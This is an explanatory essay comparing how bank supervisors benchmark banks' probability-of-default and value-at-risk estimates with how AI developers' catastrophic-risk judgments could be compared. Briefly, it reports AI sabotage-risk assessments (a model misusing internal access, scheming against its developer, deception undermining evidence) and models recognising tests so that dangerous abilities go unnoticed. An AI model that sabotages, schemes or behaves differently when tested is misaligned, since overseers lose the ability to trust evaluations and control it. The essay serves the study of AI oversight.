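# Comparing AI developers' risk judgments to detect optimistic self-assessment

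## Risk judgments by banks and by AI developers

A bank that estimates a lower chance of its borrowers defaulting can hold less capital, and an AI developer that concludes its model poses a low risk may release it sooner. In both cases, the firm that makes the estimate gains when it is low. Bank supervisors, the public authorities that monitor the soundness of banks, have dealt with this conflict of interest since the 1990s. Self-assessment of risk is much newer among frontier AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a changelog that goes back only to September 2023.

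### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. Because it absorbs losses first, more capital makes a bank safer. But banks tend to regard capital as expensive, which gives them a reason to hold no more than they must. Regulators set the minimum partly through leverage requirements, which generally depend on a bank's total assets, regardless of risk (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many other requirements are based on risk-weighted assets, a total in which loans estimated to be riskier count for more. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common rules, sets the international standard. Its *Risk-based capital requirements* sets a bank's minimum total capital at 8% of its risk-weighted assets.

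Under the standardised approach, the rules assign each loan a risk weight. The alternative is an internal model, the bank's own statistical model for estimating risk. The Basel Committee's *internal ratings-based (IRB) approach* allows banks with their supervisor's approval to use their own estimates to calculate the capital they need. The most important estimate is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. A borrower is in default when it is more than 90 days late on a material debt or when the bank thinks it is unlikely to pay in full. The other inputs are the share of the loan that the bank would lose after a default, the amount outstanding at that point and the loan's remaining term. Some banks estimate only the PD and take the loss share from the rulebook.

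An unsecured €100 million loan to a company, with two and a half years to run, shows how a bank's capital requirement depends on its own estimate of the probability of default (PD). The Basel Committee sets the share of such a loan lost in a default at 40% where the bank does not estimate it. For that loss share, *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), gives a risk weight of 82.06% at a PD of 1% and 61.88% at a PD of 0.5%. If the bank estimates a PD of 1%, the loan adds €82.06 million to risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs 8% of that, about €6.56 million, in capital. If it estimates 0.5%, it needs about €4.95 million. The lower estimate reduces the requirement by about €1.6 million, or a quarter, for the same loan to the same borrower.

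According to *Basel III C*, a Yale case study by McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), regulators worried that fixed rules would crowd out banks' efforts to understand their own risks. A 1996 amendment to the Basel rules therefore let banks use internal models for market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, and the next version of the rules extended the permission to loans. Internal models typically produced lower capital requirements than the standard method, which many observers took to be the intended reward for building them. Critics worried that a bank could lower its requirement by adjusting its model without reducing its risk, and they worried more after supervisors found that different banks' models gave very different answers for identical assets.

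The present rules limit optimistic estimates in several ways. The Basel Committee requires a probability of default (PD) to reflect the long-run average of yearly default rates, with at least five years of data from at least one source and a mix of good and bad years. Estimates may not rest purely on judgment. Banks must also add a margin of conservatism "to avoid over-optimism", and the margin must be larger where the data are poorer. Optimistic estimates can still lower a bank's capital requirement, but floors limit the reduction. The PD for most borrowers may not go below 0.05%, and a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. In the Committee's own illustration, a bank whose preferred methods produce risk-weighted assets of 76, against 140 under the standardised approach, has to use 101.5.

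### What goes into a developer's risk judgment

A developer's risk judgment is its stated conclusion about how likely or severe a harm from its model is, or whether the model has crossed a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, named in the developer's safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Another covers automating research, and the company's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

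The developer explains its judgments and the argument for them in a risk report. The argument usually starts from a threat scenario (developers say "threat model"), which describes who or what would cause the harm and how. Capability tests then give evidence on whether the model could play its part in that scenario. Next, the developer accounts for how much safeguards reduce the risk, such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of how people use the model, or protection against theft. Finally, it judges the risk that remains.

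Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 follows these steps to assess the risk of sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation. The company used the model heavily for its own coding and data generation, which would give the model opportunities for sabotage. It did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The company listed internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals as safeguards. It judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

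No formula connects these steps. A PD of 0.5% leads to one risk weight, whereas a developer has to weigh a worrying test result against a reassuring safeguard and choose a word to describe the risk. Two developers can therefore reach the same verdict for different reasons, one because its model failed the dangerous tasks and the other because it trusts its filters. Developers can also rely on evidence that would be too weak for a bank to base a PD on. METR evaluates AI models, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another of Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk from the model automating research was very low. The review found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, and that the company had based its finding about the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

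An AI developer's risk judgment is less tightly linked to the release of a model than a bank's estimate of the probability of default is to its capital requirement, and the link has changed over time. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model either because its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or because stronger safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic had also committed since the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to follow the recommendations alone. Under this version, Anthropic's risk reports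 are to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Even so, a risk judgment can delay a developer's release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical capabilities for cyberattacks. If OpenAI had judged the same test results sufficient to rule them out, it would not have had that reason to wait.

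### What counts as optimism

A risk estimate is optimistic when it is lower than the evidence available at the time supports, regardless of what happens afterwards. If a bank gives a borrower a 1% probability of default and the borrower defaults, the bank was not necessarily optimistic, since about one in a hundred such borrowers is expected to default. A developer may also have been optimistic even if its model never hurts anyone.

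Evidence often supports a range of estimates rather than a single figure, in which case an estimate is optimistic only if it falls below the range. When tests reveal little, a verdict of "very low" can be optimistic even if nobody can say what the right verdict was. METR (2026) made a criticism of this kind when it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This criticism does not imply that the risk was high.

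Firms can also overstate risk, by mistake or deliberately. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If those arguments were sound, the new rating works much like a bank's margin of conservatism.

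Optimism has at least three possible causes. Suppose the evidence on a group of borrowers supports a probability of default of 1% and a bank reports 0.5%. The cause may be deliberate shading, in which the bank's analysts report a figure they do not believe. For example, they may have calculated both figures and filed the lower one knowing that it left out a recession. The cause may instead be motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a result biases the search for evidence without anyone lying. The analysts may believe the 0.5%, but only because they looked for mistakes in every model that raised the capital requirement and accepted the first one that lowered it. Or the cause may be an honest error unrelated to anyone's interests, such as a faulty database query that dropped half the defaults.

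All three stories have counterparts at an AI company. Staff might leave out a test result they know is alarming. They might stop looking for a dangerous ability the first time the model fails to show it, even though a few more days of work would have revealed it. Or a bug in the test software might mark correct answers as wrong.

A supervisor who compares estimates can see that a bank reported 0.5%, but not why. The right response depends on the reason. A bank that deliberately understated its risk may deserve a penalty, while a bank with a broken query needs to fix it. Someone has to examine the files to tell the two cases apart.

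### Where the two settings differ

The largest difference between banks and AI developers is that banks find out how accurate their estimates were. With 10,000 similar borrowers, an estimated probability of default (PD) of 0.5% implies about 50 defaults a year; if the true rate is 1%, there will be about 100. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a single year can mislead, but an error of that size is hard to miss over a decade. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) compares banks' PDs with default rates averaged over ten years. In its latest exercise, the PDs were on average higher than the default rates in every class of loan.

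AI developers have almost no catastrophes to count, so their estimates of catastrophic risk are nearly untested. A developer might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand per year when it is really one in a hundred. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 99% at the lower rate and about 90% at the higher one, so observers could learn very little from such a decade about which rate was right. Smaller incidents and near misses are more common and can help, but using them requires an argument about what they imply for the larger harm.

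There are also far fewer AI developers than banks to compare. The EBA's exercise drew on 99 institutions, enough to say with some confidence where the middle of the group lies and which institutions are far from it. By comparison, 12 AI companies have safety frameworks, and not all of them build frontier models. In a group of five, each developer supplies a fifth of the benchmark used to judge it, and one unusual firm can shift the average a long way.

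AI systems also change much faster than borrowers do. A ten-year average makes sense for mortgages because next year's mortgages will resemble last year's. Anthropic's policy calls for a new risk report every three to six months, and even this may be slow. The August 2026 report described the situation on July 15, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Tests also become outdated. Axios noted that in the August report Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

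Finally, banks answer to supervisors, who approve their internal models. The rules define default, and every bank reports its probability of default estimates on the same scale. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, although GovAI points out that developers' own frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that ideas of what makes a risk assessment good may differ widely between organisations.

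Regulators could still try the exercise that bank supervisors use: give several developers the same system to assess, or the same file about one, and study how much their answers differ. Views vary on whether this would reveal optimism. Supporters point to banking, where having firms assess a common portfolio has helped supervisors find those whose risk estimates are well below their peers'. Others would tolerate disagreement between developers, because experts with nothing to gain also differ widely about identical hazards. A third group fears that all developers will underestimate risk together, so that none stands out. Some think the exercise is premature because developers' claims are still too vague to compare.

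## The case for comparing: what bank supervisors learn from common portfolios

A supervisor who looks at only one bank's estimates has little to judge them by. If the bank reports an average probability of default (PD) of 0.5% and its rivals report 1%, it may be understating its risk, or it may lend to safer customers. Public figures rarely show which. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) compared large banks' disclosures about their trading risk. It found considerable variation, and some indication that the variation was related to the size and mix of the banks' positions. But the disclosures were too poor for investors to tell how much of the variation reflected real differences in risk.

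Supervisors can get around this by having every bank assess the same thing. If 15 banks estimate the risk of identical positions on the same day, any differences in their estimates must come from the banks' methods, their data, their supervisors' rules or a mistake, and a supervisor can investigate each of these. This is a common-portfolio exercise, which supervisors usually call a hypothetical portfolio or benchmarking exercise. They have run such exercises across borders since 2012, and this record is the best argument for trying something similar with AI developers.

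### How an exercise runs

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013), a report on trading, describes one exercise from start to finish. Seventeen banks from nine countries volunteered, and the report gives their nationalities but not their names.

The organisers specified 42 hypothetical portfolios for the banks to assess, covering shares, interest rates, currencies, commodities and credit. Some contained one kind of trade, such as a contract on the first default among five companies, while others combined many. Each bank valued the portfolios as of 3 June 2013 and ran its own models on them until 14 June, so that all the banks faced the same market conditions.

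The organisers also specified what the banks would measure. The main figure was value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a bank's model predicts a portfolio will rarely exceed. A ten-day VaR of €1 million at 99% confidence means that the model gives a 1% chance of losing more than €1 million in ten days. Banks reported this figure every business day. Once a week they added stressed VaR, which uses prices from a turbulent period, and the incremental risk charge, which covers losses from defaults and credit downgrades.

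In July the banks sent in their results with a questionnaire about their methods. An analyst can use the answers to check whether the banks that reported low figures had something in common, such as using a short price history.

The analysts cleaned the data before comparing the banks' results. All the banks held the same imaginary trades, so their starting values should have been roughly equal. A bank whose starting value was far from the others had probably entered the trades wrongly. The analysts asked banks about every doubtful outlier and dropped the figures that a bank could neither confirm nor correct. They also dropped results from models that regulators had not approved. For the seven most complex credit portfolios, which only ten of the banks assessed, they at first set aside the starting values of two to four banks per portfolio because those banks had included the value of their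 hedges. Much of the apparent disagreement came from banks misreading the instructions, and after the banks had a chance to confirm their results, only one bank's result for one portfolio stayed out of the study.

The analysts then calculated the dispersion, or spread, of the banks' answers to the same question. One measure was the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, which allows comparison between large and small portfolios. In September, international teams of supervisors visited six of the banks to ask detailed questions about their models. Each team typically had five to eight supervisors, joined by someone from the bank's home supervisor.

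The analysts then looked for the causes by testing statistically whether banks that had made a certain modelling choice tended to report higher or lower figures. Such tests can pick up coincidences, especially with so few banks, so the supervisors also used their own judgment and sometimes overruled the results.

### What the trading studies found

Part of the spread came from supervisors' decisions rather than the banks' own judgment. In the January 2013 study, 15 banks assessed 26 mostly simple portfolios, and the Basel Committee found a substantial gap between the lowest and highest results on a diversified portfolio. Supervisors multiply VaR by at least three to get a capital requirement, and they can set a higher multiplier for a particular bank. Differences in the multiplier accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Some supervisors also did not let banks assume that gains on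 one type of risk would offset losses on another. Supervisors do not usually disclose such decisions about individual banks, so an outsider with only the published figures could easily have attributed the whole difference to the banks.

By the second study, supervisors' multipliers had moved closer together, but the banks' results were still far apart. The table shows the capital those results implied for the two most diversified portfolios, one with only the simpler trades and the other with both simple and complex trades.

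| Implied capital, December 2013 study | Simpler trades | Simple and complex trades |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bank | €8.6 million | €6.3 million |
| Mean | €13.2 million | €14.3 million |
| Highest bank | €18.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 24% | 26% |
| The same, with every multiplier set to three | 26% | 30% |

For the broader portfolio, the most cautious bank would have needed three times as much capital as the least cautious one for the same trades on the same dates. This time, equal multipliers widened the gap slightly instead of narrowing it, as would happen if supervisors had given higher multipliers to banks whose models produced low figures. The Basel Committee concluded that the vast majority of the variation came from the freedom its rules gave banks in building their models.

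The analysts could also measure how much some of these choices mattered. They collected each bank's calculation of what the portfolios would have gained or lost on past days, and used it to recalculate the bank's VaR with three choices made the same for all banks. The first was the length of the price history, since a bank that uses a single calm year will find fewer large losses than one that uses several years. The second was how to calculate a ten-day loss. Some banks measure it directly, while others multiply a one-day loss by the square root of ten, about 3.2. The third was how to identify the worst 1% of outcomes. In 250 trading days, this is two and a half days, so a bank must choose the second-worst day, the third-worst or a point in between.

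With these choices held equal, the spread fell by about a third. The other two thirds came from the histories, because the banks disagreed about what the same trades would have made or lost. A regulator comparing AI developers could make a similar adjustment to test results, for example by recalculating every developer's scores with the same number of attempts per task. If that brought two developers' verdicts closer together, the regulator would have no need to suspect the developer with the lower risk estimate of optimism.

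In both trading studies, banks that estimated ten-day losses by multiplying a one-day loss tended to report higher risk than banks that measured ten-day losses directly. The Committee attributed this to the level of market volatility at the time and warned that it would not hold under all circumstances. A supervisor who judged the second group lenient after one exercise might therefore have to reverse that judgment after another.

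Comparison can also show that a model leaves out a risk factor. For the complex credit portfolios, two banks reported much lower VaR than the others, and both had left out base correlation, a measure of how much the market expects defaults to happen together. They had not necessarily broken any rule, because the Basel standards let a bank ignore this factor if it is not material to its own holdings. But their supervisors now knew that the models would understate VaR if the banks bought many more positions of this kind.

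For these portfolios, the banks' results varied most on a measure that every bank calculated with the same formula. Each bank supplied its own estimates of default and loss as inputs. AI developers who agreed on a common template for risk reports could have the same problem if each used its own estimates of how well its safeguards work.

Repeating the exercise also let the Committee test an explanation. In the first study, the incremental risk charge had varied more than the other measures, and one suspected reason was its 99.9% confidence level, which makes the result depend on very rare events. In the second study, banks recalculated the charge for their largest diversified portfolio at the lower confidence level used for VaR, and the results did not change materially. The spread had nonetheless shrunk since the first study. The Committee thought banks had gained experience with what had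 been a new kind of model, and the second study covered only approved models.

In October 2013 the Committee used these findings to propose new rules. The rules would standardize several of the choices that had driven the results, including the period of data that banks use, and stop banks from using their own models for the complex credit portfolios. For the Basel Committee's *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014), supervisors used test portfolios again, this time to see what effect the proposed rules would have.

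### Lending: the same order, different levels

Trades are easy to invent, because any bank with a trading desk can value a share or a currency contract. The EBA considers hypothetical portfolios useful mainly for market risk, because analysts can isolate the features of a portfolio that drive the differences between banks. But assessing a borrower takes knowledge of that borrower, so for the Basel Committee's study *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (July 2013), 32 large international banks supplied their own estimates for governments, banks and companies. The banking book is roughly what a bank does not hold for trading, mainly its loans.

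The banks largely agreed on which companies were safer borrowers than others, but they disagreed on the level of risk, both in the PD and in the share of a loan they expected to lose after a default. The Committee estimated that these differences could move the capital ratio of some outlying banks by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%. Most banks fell within a narrower range.

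A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. Lenient risk estimates that shrink the risk-weighted assets to about €83 billion raise the ratio by two percentage points to 12%, while strict ones that increase them to €125 billion lower it by two points to the 8% minimum. With the same loans and capital, the bank could be well above the minimum or right at it, depending on whose estimates it used.

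Something similar could happen with AI developers. Two companies might agree that one model would be more useful than another to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but disagree about whether either model has crossed a threshold. That disagreement matters because crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. To find it, a regulator would have to ask each company whether the same model has crossed the threshold, not just which model is riskier.

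The banks agreed most closely about companies and least about governments. According to the Basel Committee, one cause may be that governments rarely default, which leaves banks with little data. AI developers have even less experience of the harms they assess, so their judgments might differ more than the banks' did. But comparison is also most useful where there are few outcomes to check judgments against.

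The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) examined loans with more defaults, using data from 35 banks on lending to households and small businesses. Averaged across the banks, estimated probabilities of default were reasonably in line with actual default rates. For individual banks the two could be much further apart, partly because retail lending depends on local conditions. A group's average can therefore look sound even when some members' estimates are far from accurate. The study also found that some estimates in banks' credit models lacked empirical support, and that some banks used data about one kind of loan to justify estimates for an unrelated kind.

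### What supervisors do with an outlier

Article 78 of the European Union's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires supervisors to compare banks' internal models. As adopted, it has banks that use such models report the results for a set of benchmark portfolios at least once a year and explain their methods. Supervisors must then assess the quality of the models, paying particular attention to large differences in capital requirements for the same exposure, systematic underestimation, and "particularly high or low diversity". Both unusually close agreement and wide disagreement are therefore reasons to examine the models more closely.

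Under Article 78, if a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, its supervisor must investigate why. The supervisor must correct the bank only if it can clearly identify that the bank's approach underestimates the capital it needs, and that differences in the underlying risk do not account for this. An unusually cautious bank may have to explain itself, but the supervisor does not have to make it lower its estimates.

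The article also restricts corrective action, which must not "lead to standardisation or preferred methods", "create wrong incentives" or "cause herd behaviour". A supervisor that made every bank below the average raise its estimates could do all three. The safest course for a bank would be to find out what the others were going to report and report the same. The spread of estimates would shrink, and the supervisor would learn less from it each year. AI developers under pressure to match one another's verdicts would have the same reason to stop making independent judgments.

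The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017) sets out how the investigation should go. Suppose a bank's models require half as much capital for loans to large companies as its peers' models do. The EBA marks the result as extreme in its annual report, and the supervisor treats that as an indication of a significant difference. The supervisor then compares the bank's estimates with actual outcomes over the past year and the past five years, and the bank's capital requirement with the requirement under the standardised approach. It also reads the model's documentation and the bank's own validation reports, and considers how many years of data the bank used, whether they included bad years, and how the bank defines default.

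For loans with few defaults, the supervisor also checks whether the bank ranks the sampled borrowers in a different order from its peers or assigns different probabilities of default to the same grades. It may find an innocent explanation, such as better collateral on the bank's loans. If the files don't contain enough information to tell, the supervisor must collect more, which it can do through questionnaires, interviews and visits. It then shares its conclusions with the EBA and the other supervisors concerned, including how much it thinks the bank may be underestimating the capital it needs.

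The European Commission states in the preamble that an extreme value does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. Supervisors use the exercise to decide where to investigate, and then investigate to find out whether there is a problem. An AI regulator would need similar powers to investigate. Without access to test records and staff, it could see that one developer had called a system safe when four others had not, but it could not find out whether that developer had been careless or had noticed something the others had missed.

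### What the European exercise finds today

The EBA (2026) published the results of its 2025 exercises in June 2026. For market risk, 43 banks from 13 jurisdictions ran their internal models on the test portfolios. The spread in VaR remained historically low, while stressed VaR and the incremental risk charge varied more. Supervisors considered most of the deviations justified.

Banks also calculated capital under the new standardised approach, where regulators prescribe the formula. Even there, the spread for the main component averaged 8%, and the EBA flagged seven banks for further review. Some of the remaining problems were about how to convert currencies and which industry a share belongs to. AI developers' judgments are unlikely to agree more closely, so a regulator should expect some spread even among developers who are trying to follow the same instructions.

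The credit exercise used data from the end of 2024 and covers banks' actual lending, so it is a less clean comparison than a test on a common portfolio. The EBA tracked 40 banks' average PDs for corporate loans and found that the interval containing 95% of the banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The change came from banks at the edges, while the middle half barely moved, as one would expect if supervisors had been pressing outliers to explain themselves.

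The EBA suggests that the decline may be due to the work of regulators and supervisors, which included common guidelines for estimating PDs and a large review of internal models by the European Central Bank. Benchmarking can therefore explain only part of the decline. The banks' customers may also have become more alike. When the EBA grouped banks by their default rates over ten years, average PDs rose with the default rates, as they should, but the groups' PDs overlapped heavily. Banks with similar default records still reported quite different PDs, and the EBA plans to study whether data length, margins of conservatism or calibration methods explain the differences.

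The exercise now also compares figures within each bank. A 2024 amendment to Article 78 added the estimates that banks make for their financial accounts, so supervisors can see two figures from the same bank for the same class of loans. For corporate loans at banks that estimate all the inputs themselves, the accounting probability of default was typically about 81% of the regulatory one. There are legitimate reasons for the gap, including the floors and safety margins in the regulatory figures and the fact that accounting figures respond more to the current state of the economy. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to compare the risk judgment it publishes with the one it relies on when deciding how to secure its own systems.

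Supervisors' judgments are the most direct evidence that the exercise catches low estimates. Supervisors considered almost half of the estimates they assessed adequate. In several portfolios, they found about 10–13% of estimates too low without justification, while the share too high without justification rarely exceeded 5%. We would expect this imbalance if banks bias their estimates downwards, but showing that they do requires a different kind of statistical analysis.

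In the same survey, however, supervisors answered in 49% of cases that they had not used the benchmarking data to identify new underestimation. The EBA explains that in many cases they were already dealing with the problem by other means. That is plausible, but it also means that supervisors often learn little new from comparison in a mature system, where they approve every model and inspect banks regularly. AI regulators know far less about how developers reach their conclusions, and would probably learn more from a first exercise than bank supervisors did from their latest one.

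### The limits that the Basel Committee set

In its trading studies, the Basel Committee did not try to judge whether banks' modelling choices were correct, and a bank at the bottom of the range may have had the best model. A comparison also would not reveal that every bank's estimate was too low, though the floor on risk-weighted assets gives some protection against this. The Committee warned that 17 banks were too few for robust statistical conclusions about which modelling choices mattered most.

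Test portfolios show how much banks' results could differ, but the results may differ more or less on real holdings. For complex credit portfolios, supervisors set a minimum capital charge that applies when a bank's own model gives a lower figure. The test results hit the minimum in only four of 68 cases, but four of the ten banks said it applied to their real positions. Anyone relying on the test alone would have concluded that the minimum hardly mattered. Similarly, a developer could assess a shared test system carefully and still be lenient about the model it was about to sell.

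The Committee also thought some variety in risk models was desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. It did not try to determine how much variety would be acceptable.

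## The case for tolerating disagreement: experts differ on identical hazards

Engineers who estimate the risk of industrial accidents have run exercises much like those of the bank supervisors, in which several teams assess the same plant and the organisers compare their answers. The teams do not own the plant and gain nothing from a low figure, yet their estimates have differed by factors of thousands. A low estimate from an AI developer is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

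### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best-documented case is the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six European countries analysed a plant that stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams included a safety regulator, a university and several research institutes. All of them received the same documents, could visit the site, and saw the answers to one another's questions. They also agreed on a list of accidents to assess, such as the rupture of a particular pipe. Otherwise each team used its own methods. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted the barriers that would have to fail first.

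The teams' estimates differed most for the arm through which trucks unload ammonia. One team expected it to break or come loose about once in 270 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years.

Some of the disagreement was about plain facts. The teams' figures for the length of one feed pipe ranged from 10 metres to 1,000. One team assumed another pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. But the teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and did not all consider the same causes of failure.

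The organisers then had the teams recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The table shows how far apart the highest and lowest estimates were before and after.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | The same, with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
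| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For the pipes, most of the spread came from facts that the teams could have settled by calling the plant, but this was not true of the other accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude (a factor of ten to a hundred), except for the truck's unloading arm, but their figures for the ship's arm and the truck's tank are also outside that range. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

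The highest estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that had considered four causes: the arm could break, the truck could move off by accident, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Databases had a failure rate only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Excluding this team, the highest estimate was about 40 times the lowest. The organisers called the team's figure exceptionally pessimistic. It may have been, but trucks do sometimes move off by accident. Nobody could have told from the numbers alone whether this team was alarmist or the other five had left something out.

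The teams also disagreed about what would happen after an accident. For ammonia spilled from a ship's tank onto water, their estimates ranged from 8% to 60% for the share that would evaporate, and from 65 metres to 10 kilometres for the distance at which the gas could still kill. For the refrigerated storage tank, they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that all the contents would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team that only part of the roof would fail.

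However, the six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, just as the banks had agreed on which companies were safer borrowers. They also all found that the plant, around which the organisers had invented a dense population, exceeded the Dutch risk limit. Under that limit, an accident expected once in 100,000 years should affect no more than about 10 people, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000. A hundredfold disagreement matters much less when the risk is far from the threshold than when it is close.

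### Other plants, similar results

An earlier European exercise, which Amendola, Contini and Ziomas reported in 1992, also used an ammonia store. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that 11 teams each carried out a full risk analysis, and the organisers then set smaller exercises to trace where the differences came from. Most teams worked through the plant's processes looking for ways they could fail, while four listed every plausible break in a pipe or component. The two approaches gave quite different results, but so did teams using the same approach. Failure rates that teams built up from the failures of individual parts differed considerably from rates in historical databases, and the teams made different assumptions. A project record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes the organisers' plan for a Dutch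 ministry to run the same software as one of the teams, to see how much the results depended on the user.

The nuclear industry had similar experiences. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy organised four benchmark exercises on nuclear risk assessment. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists their topics as system reliability, failures with a common cause, human error, and sequences of events. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) reports that in the second exercise, ten teams analysed the same water supply system at the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

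The exercise on human error is the most useful here, because the organisers removed one source of disagreement after another. Fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*) estimated how likely a reactor's staff were to make mistakes during routine tests and during a loss of outside power. Boring and colleagues explain that, for the routine tests, every team began with the same procedures, descriptions of the control panels and a video of staff doing the work. But the teams divided the work into steps so differently that comparing their answers was virtually impossible. In the second phase, the organisers specified two mistakes and told everyone to use the same two methods, but the estimates were still far apart. For the third phase, the organisers specified one mistake and supplied the whole analysis except the final number.

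The spread narrowed in this last phase, but Boring and colleagues write that the estimates were still several orders of magnitude apart in many cases, even with differences in modelling removed. One of the two methods, THERP, has analysts look up error rates in published tables. The teams sometimes chose different tables, and often chose different entries from the same table.

They also point out that the exercise compared single figures without their margins of error, so some of the disagreement may have been smaller than it looked. But allowing for the teams' own margins might not have explained much of it. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise on system reliability, each team's margin was much narrower than the spread between teams, which means the teams were more confident than their disagreement justified.

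Experts do better when they estimate the rates of errors that are common enough to count. In a study by Kirwan, which Boring and colleagues also review, 30 analysts estimated the rates of 30 human errors, nearly all with known frequencies. 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, which Boring and colleagues regard as a high degree of precision. AI developers have no such frequencies for catastrophes.

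### How much a low estimate proves

A low estimate is strong evidence of shading only if honest assessors rarely produce one. Suppose that one developer in five shades its estimates, reporting about a third of the risk it believes exists, and that honest estimates of the same hazard follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of ten of the median. If a regulator sees an estimate at a third of the median, the chance that this developer is shading rises only from 20% to about 22%.

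If two thirds of honest estimates were instead within a factor of 1.8 of the middle, the same low figure would raise the chance to nearly 60%. Banks valuing ordinary trades are closer to this second case. The threefold gap in the Basel Committee's trading study is small compared with the spread of estimates for the ammonia plant. AI developers are probably more like the chemical engineers than the banks, since they too assess rare events with little data.

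However, the assessors in these exercises did not know the plants well. Lauridsen and colleagues thought that some of the spread in their results arose because the plant's staff had limited involvement, and that it might not be typical of risk analysis. A developer knows its own model far better than the teams knew the ammonia store. The pipes also show that organisers can remove a lot of disagreement by settling the facts first, and tolerance is appropriate for the disagreement that remains.

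### Where AI assessors can reasonably differ

AI developers have no agreed method for modelling risk. The European Union's Code of Practice tells them to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define the term and that experts do not agree on which methods qualify. For catastrophic risks, experts disagree about the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters. Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review of one of them, contain at least five choices on which honest assessors could disagree.

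Assessors first have to decide which threat scenarios count. Anthropic's sabotage report relied partly on the company's belief that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. That belief is reassuring to an assessor who worries about a model scheming against its developer, but less reassuring to one who also worries about a model causing damage by pursuing an ordinary task recklessly.

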